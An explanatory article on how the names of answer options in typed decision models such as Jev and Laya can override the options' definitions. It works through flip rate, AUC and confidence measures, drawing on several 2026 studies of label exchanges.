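# How the names of answer options change and reverse the decisions of language models

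## How a model chooses between named options

Programs often use a language model to pick one answer from a fixed list, for example, to decide which department should get a support ticket or whether a security alert needs attention. Each answer on the list is an *option*. An option has a short name, its *label*, such as "billing" or "yes". In many requests it also has a *definition*, a phrase or sentence that states what choosing the option means. Developers put the rule in the definition and use the label mainly to read the answer back. But in experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers found that changing the labels while keeping the same definitions can change a model's decisions, and that some labels reverse the decisions of some models.

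### One request, part by part

Take the security alert. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, put 300 questions about such alerts to several models, each time with the instruction "This alert reflects genuinely malicious or unauthorised activity." A request of that kind could look like this (the alert and the two definitions are illustrative):

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
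| State | At 03:12 a payroll account logged in from a new country and copied 40,000 employee records. |
| Question | This alert reflects genuinely malicious or unauthorised activity. |
| Option "no" | The activity has an ordinary, authorised explanation. |
| Option "yes" | Someone acted maliciously or without permission. |

The *state* is the case the model has to judge, and it changes with each alert. The question here is a statement that may or may not be true of the state. "No" and "yes" are the labels (many papers call them "option names"), and the sentences beside them are the definitions.

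A model could answer this request quite well without the definitions, because the question and the word "yes" already make the meaning clear. It needs the definitions when a rule is specific to one company. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) gives the example of a firm that escalates a ticket only if the customer is on its Enterprise plan and wants a refund. No model could have learnt that rule from general text, and the label "escalate" does not contain it, so the definition is the only part of the options where the developer can state it.

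### From scores to probabilities

Inside the model, each option gets a score, which may be any number. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of option $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Suppose that "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 0.5. Then e to the power 2.0 is about 7.39 and e to the power 0.5 about 1.65, which add up to 9.04. "Yes" gets 7.39/9.04, or 0.82, and "no" gets 0.18. The model's answer is the option with the highest probability, so here it is "yes".

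The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result. Some systems also divide every score by a fixed number, the temperature, to make the probabilities more or less extreme. A temperature of 2 would lower the probability of "yes" from 0.82 to 0.68 without changing the decision.

Softmax uses only the score of each option, so where a score comes from does not affect the result. If the word "no" by itself added 2 points to its option, the scores would be 2.0 for "yes" and 2.5 for "no". The probability of "yes" would fall to 0.38, and the model would answer "no" to the same alert under the same definitions.

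A list can have more than two options. In Thoughtworks' *Evaluating decision models for document categorization*, a model chooses a document's domain from the labels "legal", "medical", "finance" and "technology". The definition of "legal" is "contracts, litigation, statutes, court rulings, legal obligations". For one legal document, the model returned probabilities of 0.826 for "legal", 0.122 for "finance", 0.032 for "technology" and 0.021 for "medical". For cooking recipes and a poem, which fit none of the four labels, the top probability was below a preset threshold, so the program filed them as uncategorised. Developers value these probabilities because their software can use them to decide whether to accept an answer or pass the case on.

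### General language models and typed decision models

An ordinary language model can choose between named options without special training. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. A developer writes the state, the question and the options into a prompt, then compares the probabilities of the option labels as the next words. If "yes" has 0.30, "no" has 0.10 and other words share the remaining 0.60, the developer drops the other words and rescales the two to 0.75 and 0.25. Alternatively, the developer can let the model write a reply and match it to an option. Researchers call any such procedure a *readout*.

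The method predates current products. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, trace it to work that recast classification as predicting one word from a small set, and to GPT-3, which popularized scoring answers by their likelihood. They add that the earlier literature had already documented biases from the wording and order of labels. Azizi and colleagues run the method on open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families.

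A *typed decision model* does the same operation and nothing else. "Typed" comes from programming, where a type fixes in advance which values a variable may hold. In Tang and Zheng's definition, the caller declares the options in the request, and the model returns a probability for exactly those options and writes no free text. The caller can ask several questions about one state in a single request, and the model evaluates each without seeing its answers to the others. Because the model generates no text, each decision takes a single pass through the network. The clearest gains are in speed and price. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 early papers and found no sign that the typed readout is more accurate in itself than a comparable readout from an ordinary language model. As they point out, their evidence spans only the nine days after the first release, so it is thin, but it suggests treating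 the two kinds of system as closely related.

That first release was Jev, which TypeSafe, a company founded by the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida, opened to early access on 15 September 2026. At its release Jev took three types of question. A Choice question asks for one of several named options, a Score question for a place on a scale, and a Noul question for the probability that a statement is true. Version 1.14 added Box questions, which, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, ask for the coordinates of a rectangle around a target in an image. Sun and colleagues use Choice questions in their experiments because these keep the label and the definition as separate pieces of text. TypeSafe runs Jev on its own servers and has published neither the architecture nor the training data, so outsiders can measure what Jev returns when they change a label but cannot trace how the label acts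 inside it.

Three models with open weights matter here: Laya, VON and Open-Jev. Anyone can download their trained parameters and run or alter them. Laya comes from the company ConvAI Innovations and exists in several versions, or checkpoints; VON and Open-Jev are separate projects. Each model is built on an *encoder*, a network that processes a whole text at once and produces a list of numbers for each token, whereas a chat model would go on to write the next word. Laya and VON use ModernBERT, which *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024) introduced as a faster substitute for an older family of encoders. Open-Jev uses DeBERTa-v3-large. The best guide to that encoder's size is sjrhuschlee's *deberta-v3-large-nli-v1*, a classifier built on it, which Hugging Face lists at 435 million parameters.

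| System | Access | Base encoder | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | hosted service | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Laya, two checkpoints | open weights | ModernBERT | 421 million each |
| Laya, multilingual checkpoint | open weights | ModernBERT | 322 million |
| VON | open weights | ModernBERT | 395 million |
| Open-Jev | open weights | DeBERTa-v3-large | about 435 million (encoder) |

These models are small. The largest Qwen2.5 model that Azizi and colleagues test has 7 billion parameters, about seventeen times as many as Laya. Several unrelated projects and a dataset share the name Open-Jev, but here it always means the checkpoint that Sun and colleagues evaluated.

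Microsoft, OpenAI, Cloudflare, Perplexity and Amazon have since released their own decision models, all within weeks of Jev, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market*. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Azizi and colleagues tested these models, so their results may not apply to them.

### What "type-safe" guarantees

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) writes that Jev "never makes type errors". A type error here is an answer outside the declared list, such as "probably" when the options are "yes" and "no". Software built around a chat model has to handle such errors, but a typed decision model cannot make them. It masks the score of every undeclared candidate before the softmax, so all the probability falls on the declared options. The open models' code guarantees this for any input and any weights. For Jev, the claim rests on TypeSafe's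 documentation, though nothing in the tests by Sun and colleagues contradicts it.

Because the guarantee holds for "any weights", a network with random weights, which has learnt nothing, would also have a type-error rate of 0%. The guarantee restricts the probability to the valid options, but not how the model divides it among them. Almeida also claims that Jev "can't" hallucinate, which is true in the narrow sense that it writes no sentences and so cannot invent one. It can still give the wrong option a probability of 0.95, and Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* notes that Jev can misclassify its input. Sun and colleagues recorded a type-error rate of 0% in every condition of their study, including those in which most of a model's decisions were reversed, so a program that checks only for valid answers would have accepted all the reversed decisions.

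### Accuracy, and why it misses the problem

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the model picks the correct option. When one of two answers is correct more often than the other, a model can score above 50% by always giving that answer. In the main data of Sun and colleagues, "yes" is correct for 57.5% of 1,200 questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 57.5%. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on the cases where "yes" is correct and the accuracy on the cases where "no" is correct. The model that always answers "yes" gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

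Neither figure can show whether a model follows the labels or the definitions, because in an ordinary test the two agree. The label "legal" and the list of contracts, statutes and court rulings behind it lead to the same documents. A model that ignores every definition and a model that ignores every label could both score 90% on Thoughtworks' documents. The difference would appear only when a developer wrote a definition that departs from the everyday sense of its label, which is when the definition matters. Among 27 papers from the first weeks that could sensibly have included such a check, Tang and Zheng found only one that tested whether decisions stay the same under different labels.

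### Flip rate

An experimenter can separate the effect of a label's name from the effect of its definition by swapping the definitions. In the *aligned* version of the alert request, "yes" stands for malicious activity and "no" for an innocent explanation. In the *exchanged* version, "yes" stands for an innocent explanation and "no" for malicious activity, and the request states this pairing explicitly. If the alert is malicious, the correct answer is "yes" in the aligned version and "no" in the exchanged version.

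| Version | Correct answer | Model that follows definitions | Model that follows labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | "yes" (malicious) | "yes" (malicious) | "yes" (malicious) |
| Exchanged | "no" (malicious) | "no" (malicious) | "yes" (innocent) |

The model that follows definitions returns a different word and makes the same decision. The model that follows labels returns the same word, and its decision has flipped. What counts is the definition selected, whatever word the model returns for it. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which that selection differs between two versions of a request:

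$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{cases in which the selected definition changes}}{\text{all cases}}$$

If 65 of 1,000 alerts get a different decision after the exchange, the flip rate is 6.5%. The flip rate is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but that also means it can't show whether the decisions got better or worse. A few flips may also be noise. When Sun and colleagues ran the same 300 questions through Jev twice, up to 1.33% of its decisions changed, so a flip rate of 2% on Jev would be weak evidence that the exchange had any effect.

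### AUC

A high flip rate can mean either that the exchange made the model unsure, so that its answers could go either way, or that it made the model rank the cases backwards. The *AUC* (area under the curve) distinguishes between the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a malicious alert, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

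Let two malicious alerts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones 0.7 and 0.2, where the score is the probability that the model gives to the "malicious" definition. There are four ways to pair a malicious alert with a harmless one:

- 0.9 against 0.7: the malicious alert is higher
- 0.9 against 0.2: the malicious alert is higher
- 0.6 against 0.7: the harmless alert is higher
- 0.6 against 0.2: the malicious alert is higher

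The malicious alert scores higher than the harmless one in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. (A tie would count as half a pair.) Replacing every score x with 1 − x gives the malicious alerts scores of 0.1 and 0.4 and the harmless ones 0.3 and 0.8. The malicious alert then scores higher in only one pair, 0.4 against 0.3, so the AUC is 0.25.

Halving every original score would be a milder fault. The malicious alerts would score 0.45 and 0.30 and the harmless ones 0.35 and 0.10, so a program that raises an alarm above 0.5 would never raise one, and its balanced accuracy would drop from 75% to 50%. But the alerts would stay in the same order, so the AUC would still be 0.75, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 would restore every decision. With the reversed scores, balanced accuracy is 50% or below at any threshold. An AUC well under 0.5 is therefore worse than one near 0.5, because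 the model still separates the two kinds of case but gives the higher scores to the wrong kind. Sun and colleagues found an AUC well under 0.5 for Laya when they exchanged the definitions of "yes" and "no".

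## When exchanging the labels reverses the ranking

In September 2026, Sun and colleagues asked Laya 1,200 two-option questions twice. The second time, they swapped the two labels' definitions but kept the state, the question, and the wording of the labels and definitions the same. The correct answer depended on the definition, so the correct label switched too, as in the alert example.

With the labels "yes" and "no", Laya switched to the other definition on 76.9% of the questions, or about 923 of them. With the control labels, "0" and "1", it switched on 6.5%, or 78. Both tests exchanged the definitions, so the difference of 70.4 percentage points must be due at least partly to the words "yes" and "no".

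The flips made the decisions much worse. With yes/no, balanced accuracy fell from 87.2% to 28.4% and the AUC from 0.938 to 0.232. It helps to compare these figures with two imaginary models that start from Laya's aligned scores, one using only the definitions and the other only the labels:

| After the exchange, yes/no | Definitions only | Laya, measured | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0% | 76.9% | 100% |
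| Balanced accuracy | 87.2% | 28.4% | 12.8% |
| AUC | 0.938 | 0.232 | 0.062 |

The last column is calculated for a model that uses only the labels, so it gives "yes" the same probability as before. When "yes" switches from the malicious definition to the innocent one, the probability of the malicious definition changes from x to 1 − x. This reverses the order of every pair of alerts, so the AUC becomes 1 − 0.938, or about 6%. Laya is much closer to this model than to the other, but its AUC doesn't fall that low. On roughly 277 questions it returned the other word and kept its decision, so the definitions still have some influence.

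### The four decision tasks

Each task supplied 300 questions. Before the exchange, Laya handled all four fairly well:

| Task | Statement to judge | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | The invoice matches the purchase order and the recorded delivery | 87.8% | 0.971 |
| Agent traces | The trace requires human review | 87.4% | 0.947 |
| Security | The alert reflects malicious or unauthorised activity | 93.1% | 0.987 |
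| Customer service | The conversation requires a human agent | 78.6% | 0.914 |

These starting figures matter because a model that can't do a task has no accurate ranking to reverse. Even on customer service, where it did worst, Laya ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 91% of the time. The gap between yes/no and 0/1 appeared in every task, so the overall result doesn't come from one unusual task.

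The four tasks correspond to the four workflows of Typed Decisions, a synthetic benchmark. According to *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026), Laya's developer trained its Typed-Decisions checkpoint on all 1,200 of the benchmark's training cases. The benchmark's "correct" answers are averages of three answers from another language model, which agrees with itself only 73.5% of the time. So the high starting accuracy of 87% mostly shows that Laya has learnt to imitate that model on familiar kinds of case. Laya would probably start from a lower accuracy on an unfamiliar workflow, but this is no reason to doubt the flips, since the flip rate doesn't depend on the correct answers.

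### A reversed ranking and a lost one

Laya's AUC of 0.232 is well below 0.5, the value for a random ranking, so its scores still carry a good deal of information about the cases. Reversing every answer after the exchange would give a balanced accuracy of 71.6% and an AUC of 0.768. But a program that did this would need a way to detect that the labels and definitions conflict, because reversing the answers to the aligned questions would lower balanced accuracy from 87.2% to 12.8%.

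Changing the threshold is the usual remedy when a classifier says "yes" too often or too rarely. It can't help much here, and a short calculation shows how little. Choose any threshold. Let *t* be the share of positive cases that score at or above it, and *s* the share of negative cases that score below it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Each of those positive cases also scores above each of those negative cases, so at least *t* × *s* of all positive–negative pairs are in the right order. This gives

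$$t \times s \le \text{AUC}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{t+s}{2} \le \frac{1+\text{AUC}}{2}.$$

The second inequality holds because neither share can exceed 1, so their sum is largest when one is 1 and the other equals the AUC. For an AUC of 0.232, the ceiling is 61.6%. Laya would reach this ceiling only if its scores had the most favourable arrangement possible, and it would still be about 26 points below where it started.

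Adjusting the temperature does not correct the reversed ranking either. Nandakishore found that Laya's Typed-Decisions checkpoint is less confident than its accuracy warrants, and that a single temperature of 0.469 cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.204 to 0.037 on held-out cases. But with two options, any positive temperature leaves the cases in the same order, so it would make the reversed scores more or less extreme and leave the AUC at 0.232.

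Sun and colleagues also illustrate the milder faults, using 1,668 questions without definitions that they put to a decision head they call span-mean. Balanced accuracy was 57.7% with both the 0/1 and the f/t labels, but the AUC was 0.763 with 0/1 and 0.514 with f/t. The 0/1 scores still rank the cases reasonably well, so a better threshold could recover many of the decisions, while the f/t scores rank them barely better than chance.

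### Why a high flip rate is not enough

The flip rate alone could not have revealed Laya's reversal. Halving the scores of the four alerts in the earlier AUC example moves three of them below 0.5, which gives a flip rate of 75%, almost the same as Laya's, but leaves the ranking unchanged. A model that always answers "yes" has a flip rate of 100%, because it selects the malicious definition for every alert before the exchange and the innocent one for every alert afterwards. Its balanced accuracy is 50% both times because its answers don't depend on the alerts.

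The labels "negative" and "positive" are a real example of this disagreement between the measures. Exchanging the two labels flipped decisions but left the AUC above 0.5. Yes/no is the only pair in the paper's main table whose AUC falls below chance. One figure caption suggests that the reversal is more widespread, but the table does not support that for these 1,200 questions.

A second pair of labels does reverse the ranking on the 600 questions that Sun and colleagues had left out because their definitions begin with the words "no" and "yes". After the exchange, the option "yes" has a definition that starts with "no", so the label contradicts both the definition's meaning and its first word. On these questions, exchanging yes/no flipped 87.7% of the decisions, 77.2 points more than exchanging 0/1. The AUC fell to 0.086 for yes/no and to 0.030 for false/true. Sun and colleagues treat these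 figures as an upper bound, which seems right, since nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from the label and how much from the word inside the definition.

### Jev and Open-Jev

Sun and colleagues also ran the label exchange on Jev and Open-Jev. For both models, as for Laya, random strings gave flip rates close to those of the neutral controls. The figures for Jev and Open-Jev need more careful interpretation than Laya's.

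Jev is difficult to test because it may answer the same request differently on another occasion. Its test–retest floor, the share of decisions that change when the request doesn't, was at most 1.33%, or 4 decisions in 300. That is low enough for the experiment to detect a flip rate of 6.5%, the rate Laya showed for 0/1, which would be about 20 decisions in 300. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, measured such a floor for their own test of label names by sending 40 states to Jev five times each.

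They also point out that Jev returns probabilities rounded to two decimal places. Cases that differ slightly inside the model can therefore get the same score, and a tie counts as half a pair in the AUC. TypeSafe can also change the model behind a name at any time, so a result for Jev describes the service on the day of the test. Rafe and Das fixed the version at 1.13.0 for this reason.

Open-Jev has a lower flip rate than Laya, but this is weak evidence that it follows definitions better, because it was less accurate before the labels were exchanged. With aligned labels, its balanced accuracy was 59.8% to 63.9%, depending on the kind of label, compared with 79.4% to 89.6% for Laya. A model that always selects the same definition, whatever the state and the labels, has a flip rate of 0% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, and Open-Jev's results are closer to these figures than Laya's are. Sun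 and colleagues accept that Open-Jev's low flip rate may partly reflect a preference for one of the definitions.

### Questions with three to sixteen options

With more than two options, the labels can be exchanged in more than one way. Sun and colleagues shifted the labels by one position, so that each definition received another definition's label. In their worked example, Laya has to say what number a short computer program stores in its result. The right answer is 0.

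| Definition (shortened) | Original label | Probability | New label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program stores 5 | 5 | 19.4% | −3 | 18.3% |
| The program stores −3 | −3 | 15.6% | −17 | 20.5% |
| The program stores −17 | −17 | 14.5% | 0 | 41.2% |
| The program stores 0 | 0 | 50.4% | 5 | 19.9% |

The label "0" had 50.4% before the change and still has 41.2% after it, although it now belongs to a definition that gives the result as −17. The correct definition drops to 19.9%, almost exactly what its new label, "5", had before. The digit 0 is not a neutral label here, because it is one of the possible answers to the question and can bias the model towards an answer just as "yes" can.

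One example proves little, and the wider test, on questions with three to sixteen options, isn't strong evidence either. Laya's accuracy with the original labels was only 56.4%, so some of its flips may correct errors. Sun and colleagues call the result directional. It suggests that labels can mislead the model in longer lists too, but it doesn't reliably measure how often.

A study of ordinary language models provides better evidence on long lists. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked Mistral-7B to sort political texts into categories from three codebooks, the manuals in which social scientists define their categories. They then moved every definition to a different label, in ten different ways, and tested 1,000 documents from each collection. They recorded whether each answer fitted the new definitions, the original meaning of the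 labels, or neither.

| Collection | Categories | Fits the new definitions | Fits the original labels | Another category | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

Picking one of the eight protest categories at random would match the new definitions 12.5% of the time, slightly more often than Mistral-7B did. In the other two collections, the model did only a little better than the random rates of 8.3% and 2.0%. So it hardly followed the new definitions in any of the three collections, and its answers matched the original labels more often in all of them.

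But the table also shows why results from two options don't carry over neatly. With two options, a model that doesn't follow the definition must select the other one. With twelve, Mistral-7B mostly chose a category that neither the definitions nor the old labels supported. The rearranged codebook seems to have disrupted its answers on political violence more than it redirected them. (Even the original labels may not have been a great help there, since some of the categories depend on who attacked whom.)

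### Labels without definitions, definitions without labels

Exchanging the labels makes their names conflict with their definitions. Azizi and colleagues also removed each in turn to show what a model can do with the other alone. They used 833 questions from three older language tasks. SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, and CB, with only 56 questions, is similar to RTE but has three possible answers. They removed the names by replacing them with letters such as A and B, and they deleted the definitions.

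| Model (accuracy, %) | Both | Label only | Definition only | Neither | Exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, Typed-Decisions | 84.9 | 85.6 | 79.7 | 56.9 | 13.6 |
| Laya, English | 86.7 | 86.2 | 81.2 | 55.2 | 12.4 |
| Laya, multilingual | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 21.8 |
| VON | 85.1 | 51.0 | 85.1 | 51.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.1 | 66.4 | 67.9 | 48.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.5 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 54.7 | 20.7 |
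| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 73.6 | 66.2 | 55.0 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.3 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 48.5 | 52.9 |

In the first row, Laya gets 79.7% right with the definitions alone and 56.9% with neither definitions nor labels, so it can use the definitions. But when the labels are present, removing the definitions does no harm. Accuracy is 84.9% with both and 85.6% with the labels alone, a difference well within the margin of error. Laya seems not to use the definitions whenever the label already suggests an answer.

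In ordinary use, a developer would not notice this neglect. One who measured 84.9% accuracy on film reviews might reasonably credit the carefully written definitions, when the words "positive" and "negative" would have been enough. The neglect shows only in the last column, where accuracy falls to 13.6%.

That figure is, if anything, more extreme than the one from Sun and colleagues. If Laya had ignored the definitions completely, exchanging the labels would have turned its 84.9% into about 15.1%, though this is approximate because CB has three classes. The measured 13.6% has a 95% interval from 11.3% to 15.8%, which includes 15.1%, so the experiment detected no influence of the definitions on these questions. But on the four business tasks, balanced accuracy stayed about 16 points above the level of a model that used only the labels. A plausible reason is that "positive" almost answers a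 question about a film review by itself, while "yes" has no connection to invoices until the model has read the question. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether this is the cause.

The general language models are also affected, but less uniformly. Qwen2.5-1.5B falls to 20.7%, close to the level expected if it followed only the labels. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B lose 32 and 30 points and fall to about 50%, where the labels and the definitions each seem to determine about half the answers. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether both sources influence these two models about equally on every question, or whether the models follow the label on some questions and the definition on others.

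VON is an exception because its program passes it only the definitions, so exchanging the labels doesn't change its input. Removing the definitions leaves it guessing. Its score stays at 85.1% when the labels are exchanged, which shows that the definitions are good enough for answering these questions. Badly written definitions therefore can't explain why Laya's score collapses. One may still object that a request with contradictory labels has no clear right answer.

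Laya's training on the Typed Decisions benchmark can't fully explain these results. The English checkpoint, from which the developer made the Typed-Decisions one, didn't have that training, and it also falls from 86.7% to 12.4% on the language tasks. The training may still have partly tied Laya to "yes" and "no". When Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the original categories, both models kept to the original labels more often, by 4.6 to 29.4 points, and became no more reliable at following new definitions.

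### When confidence points to the wrong answers

A developer may not mind a few wrong decisions if the model is unsure about them, because the program can pass the doubtful ones to a person or a larger model. Such a program relies on the model's *confidence*, one number for how decided the answer is. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, sets out three versions in use. For *k* options, with top probability *p* and entropy *H* (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread), they are

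$$c_{\max} = p, \qquad c_J = \frac{kp-1}{k-1}, \qquad c_H = 1-\frac{H}{\log k}.$$

Jev reports the second. Laya reports the first as "answer confidence" and the third as "confidence". For an answer with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, the three values are 0.82, 0.64 and 0.32, so Laya's numbers are not directly comparable with Jev's. With two options, however, all three measures put a model's answers in the same order, and only the order matters here.

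To check how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, researchers calculate another AUC, usually written "AUROC", which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Brom found values from 0.80 to 0.96 for Laya and Jev in ordinary use, so both models were usually more confident when they were right. The values depend on the task. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), where the models judged the quality of other systems' answers, Jev's AUROC was 0.75 to 0.88, but Laya's was 0.48 to 0.53, no better than chance.

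Exchanged labels push Laya's confidence well below chance. Azizi and colleagues measured it on the same 833 questions:

| Model | Mean confidence, aligned | Mean confidence, exchanged | AUC of confidence, aligned | AUC of confidence, exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, Typed-Decisions | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Laya, English | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Laya, multilingual | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
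| VON | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

After the exchange, Laya is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model that used only the labels would show the same pattern, because it would give the same word with the same confidence as before, but every right answer would become wrong and every wrong answer right. The clear cases it used to get right with high confidence would become confident errors. Its AUC of confidence would go from 0.81 to 0.19, from 0.82 to 0.18 and from 0.73 to 0.27. All three Laya checkpoints are within about 0.05 of the values after the exchange.

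This reversal is different from the one Sun and colleagues measured. Their AUC compares malicious alerts with harmless ones, using the probability of the malicious definition. The AUC of confidence compares right answers with wrong answers, whichever definition the model selected. Either AUC can fall below 0.5 while the other stays above it. Suppose the model gives the malicious definition a probability of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 for three malicious alerts, and 0.4 for each of three harmless ones. The malicious alert scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC for malicious against harmless alerts is 0.67, better than chance. But the model gives its five right answers a probability of 0.6 each and its one wrong answer 0.95, so the AUC of its confidence is 0.

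The two reversals also affect different systems. The first spoils any alarm that goes off when the probability of "malicious" passes a threshold, and any list that puts the most suspicious alerts at the top. The second spoils the arrangement in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, where a program accepts Jev's answer if Jev's confidence is high and otherwise sends the question to a stronger model. According to Nandakishore's summary, that program accepted 53.7% of Jev's answers and kept about 99% of the stronger model's accuracy, for around 60% of its price. With Laya's exchanged labels, the same kind of program would tend to accept the wrong answers and pay for a stronger model to check the right ones.

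The developer would also have trouble noticing the problem from the average confidence. For the English checkpoint, it fell only from 0.61 to 0.59 while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 12.4%.

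## What neutral and random labels show

Exchanging two labels has a side effect. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the labels keep their places in the list and the definitions change places. With the labels 0 and 1, a question about whether a person should check an AI agent's work looks like this:

| Place in the list | Aligned | Exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0: No human attention is warranted. | 0: A human should inspect this run. |
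| Second | 1: A human should inspect this run. | 1: No human attention is warranted. |

The exchange also changes the order of the options, so a model that tends to choose the first one would flip some decisions even if it ignored the labels. A control therefore has to repeat the exchange with *neutral* labels, which favour neither answer, so that only the new order can cause flips. Laya flipped 6.0% of its decisions with A/B, about as few as with 0/1, so the order seems to explain little of the effect of yes/no.

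Subtracting the control assumes that the order has the same effect whatever the labels are. Rafe and Das avoided this assumption by moving the labels and leaving each definition in its place, so the order of the definitions couldn't explain any change in the decisions. When they swapped "no" and "yes", Jev changed 50.5% of its decisions on the two-option workflow questions, compared with 1.3% when they repeated identical requests.

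### Random strings

Digits and letters have a usual order and their own associations, so Sun and colleagues also generated 15 pairs of random five-character strings, such as "xg6a6" and "e97ce". The strings are not words, and no pair has a numerical or alphabetical order. They ran all 15 pairs on Laya and Open-Jev and five on Jev, then compared the results with those for *polar pairs*, which are labels with conventional opposite meanings.

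| Labels (mean flip rate, %) | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 6.9 | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| 0/1 and A/B | 7.9 | 14.8 | 1.9 |
| Absent/present, negative/positive, rejected/accepted | 50.2 | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| Yes/no and false/true | 70.7 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

(The figures for Laya and Open-Jev include the 600 questions whose definitions begin with "no" and "yes", which is why Laya's are a little higher here than on the main 1,200.)

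Random strings hardly affected the accuracy of Laya and Jev. Before the exchange, Laya's balanced accuracy was 86.2% with random strings and 87.1% with 0/1 and A/B, and Jev's was 71.5% with both kinds of label. These two models could do the task from the definitions when the labels meant nothing. Open-Jev's balanced accuracy was only 60.6% with random strings, so its low flip rate is still weak evidence.

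### Polarity and familiarity

Sun and colleagues separate the two polar pairs that Laya produced as answers in its training, yes/no and false/true, from the three it did not. On the main 1,200 questions, Laya's mean flip rate is 6.25% for the neutral pairs, 47.25% for the three polar pairs it never produced and 63.29% for the two it did. They attribute the first rise of 41.0 points to polarity and the further 16.0 points to familiarity. Familiarity here means only that Laya had used the labels as answers, since its encoder must have seen words such as "accepted" many times in ordinary text.

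The individual pairs support one part of this division better than the other:

| Pair (flip rate, %) | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 76.9 | 19.5 | 32.5 |
| false/true | 49.7 | 47.8 | 31.9 |
| absent/present | 47.8 | 24.1 | 15.2 |
| negative/positive | 48.3 | 23.4 | 4.2 |
| rejected/accepted | 45.8 | 8.2 | 13.8 |
| 0/1 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| A/B | 6.0 | 26.0 | 1.7 |

On Laya, polarity has a clear effect. Every polar pair flips at least 39 points more decisions than 0/1, and each also flips more than 0/1 within each of the four tasks.

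The effect of familiarity comes almost entirely from yes/no. False/true was equally part of Laya's training, but it flips only 1.4 points more decisions than negative/positive, which was not part of it. The familiarity step would be 2.4 points if false/true were the only familiar pair and 29.7 if yes/no were, and the reported 16.0 is the average of the two. There are ten ways to choose two pairs out of five, so even if familiarity had no effect, the two familiar pairs would have the highest flip rates one time in ten. The paper's confidence intervals don't account for this possibility, because they come from resampling the cases and not the label pairs.

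The results from the other models are inconclusive. Jev's figures seem to differ more clearly between the familiar pairs and the rest, but "familiar" here means familiar from Laya's training, and Jev's training is unknown. Open-Jev flips fewer decisions with yes/no than with absent/present or negative/positive.

How well the labels suit the question could also explain the results, instead of familiarity. The questions in these tests are statements, and "yes" and "true" are normal replies to a statement, while "present" is not. The labels used in Laya's training are also the ones that suit the question best, so five pairs of labels are not enough to separate the two explanations. Training two copies of Laya that differ only in their answer labels could help separate them.

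The results by task suggest that the fit between label and question does matter. Rejected/accepted flips 92.0% of Laya's invoice decisions, about as many as yes/no at 92.7%, but only 12.3% of its security decisions. Companies accept or reject invoices, but the two words have little to do with security alerts. Negative/positive fits this explanation less well, because it flips 90.3% of the invoice decisions but only 13.0% of the security decisions, even though "positive" is a common term for a detected threat.

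### Is 0/1 neutral?

In most programming languages 0 stands for false and 1 for true. The aligned requests follow this convention by attaching 0 to the definition under which the statement doesn't hold. Swapping the definitions therefore breaks a convention with 0/1 too, though a weaker one than with yes/no. If Laya had learnt this convention, some of the flips in the control would come from the meaning of the digits, and subtracting the control would make the effect of yes/no look too small.

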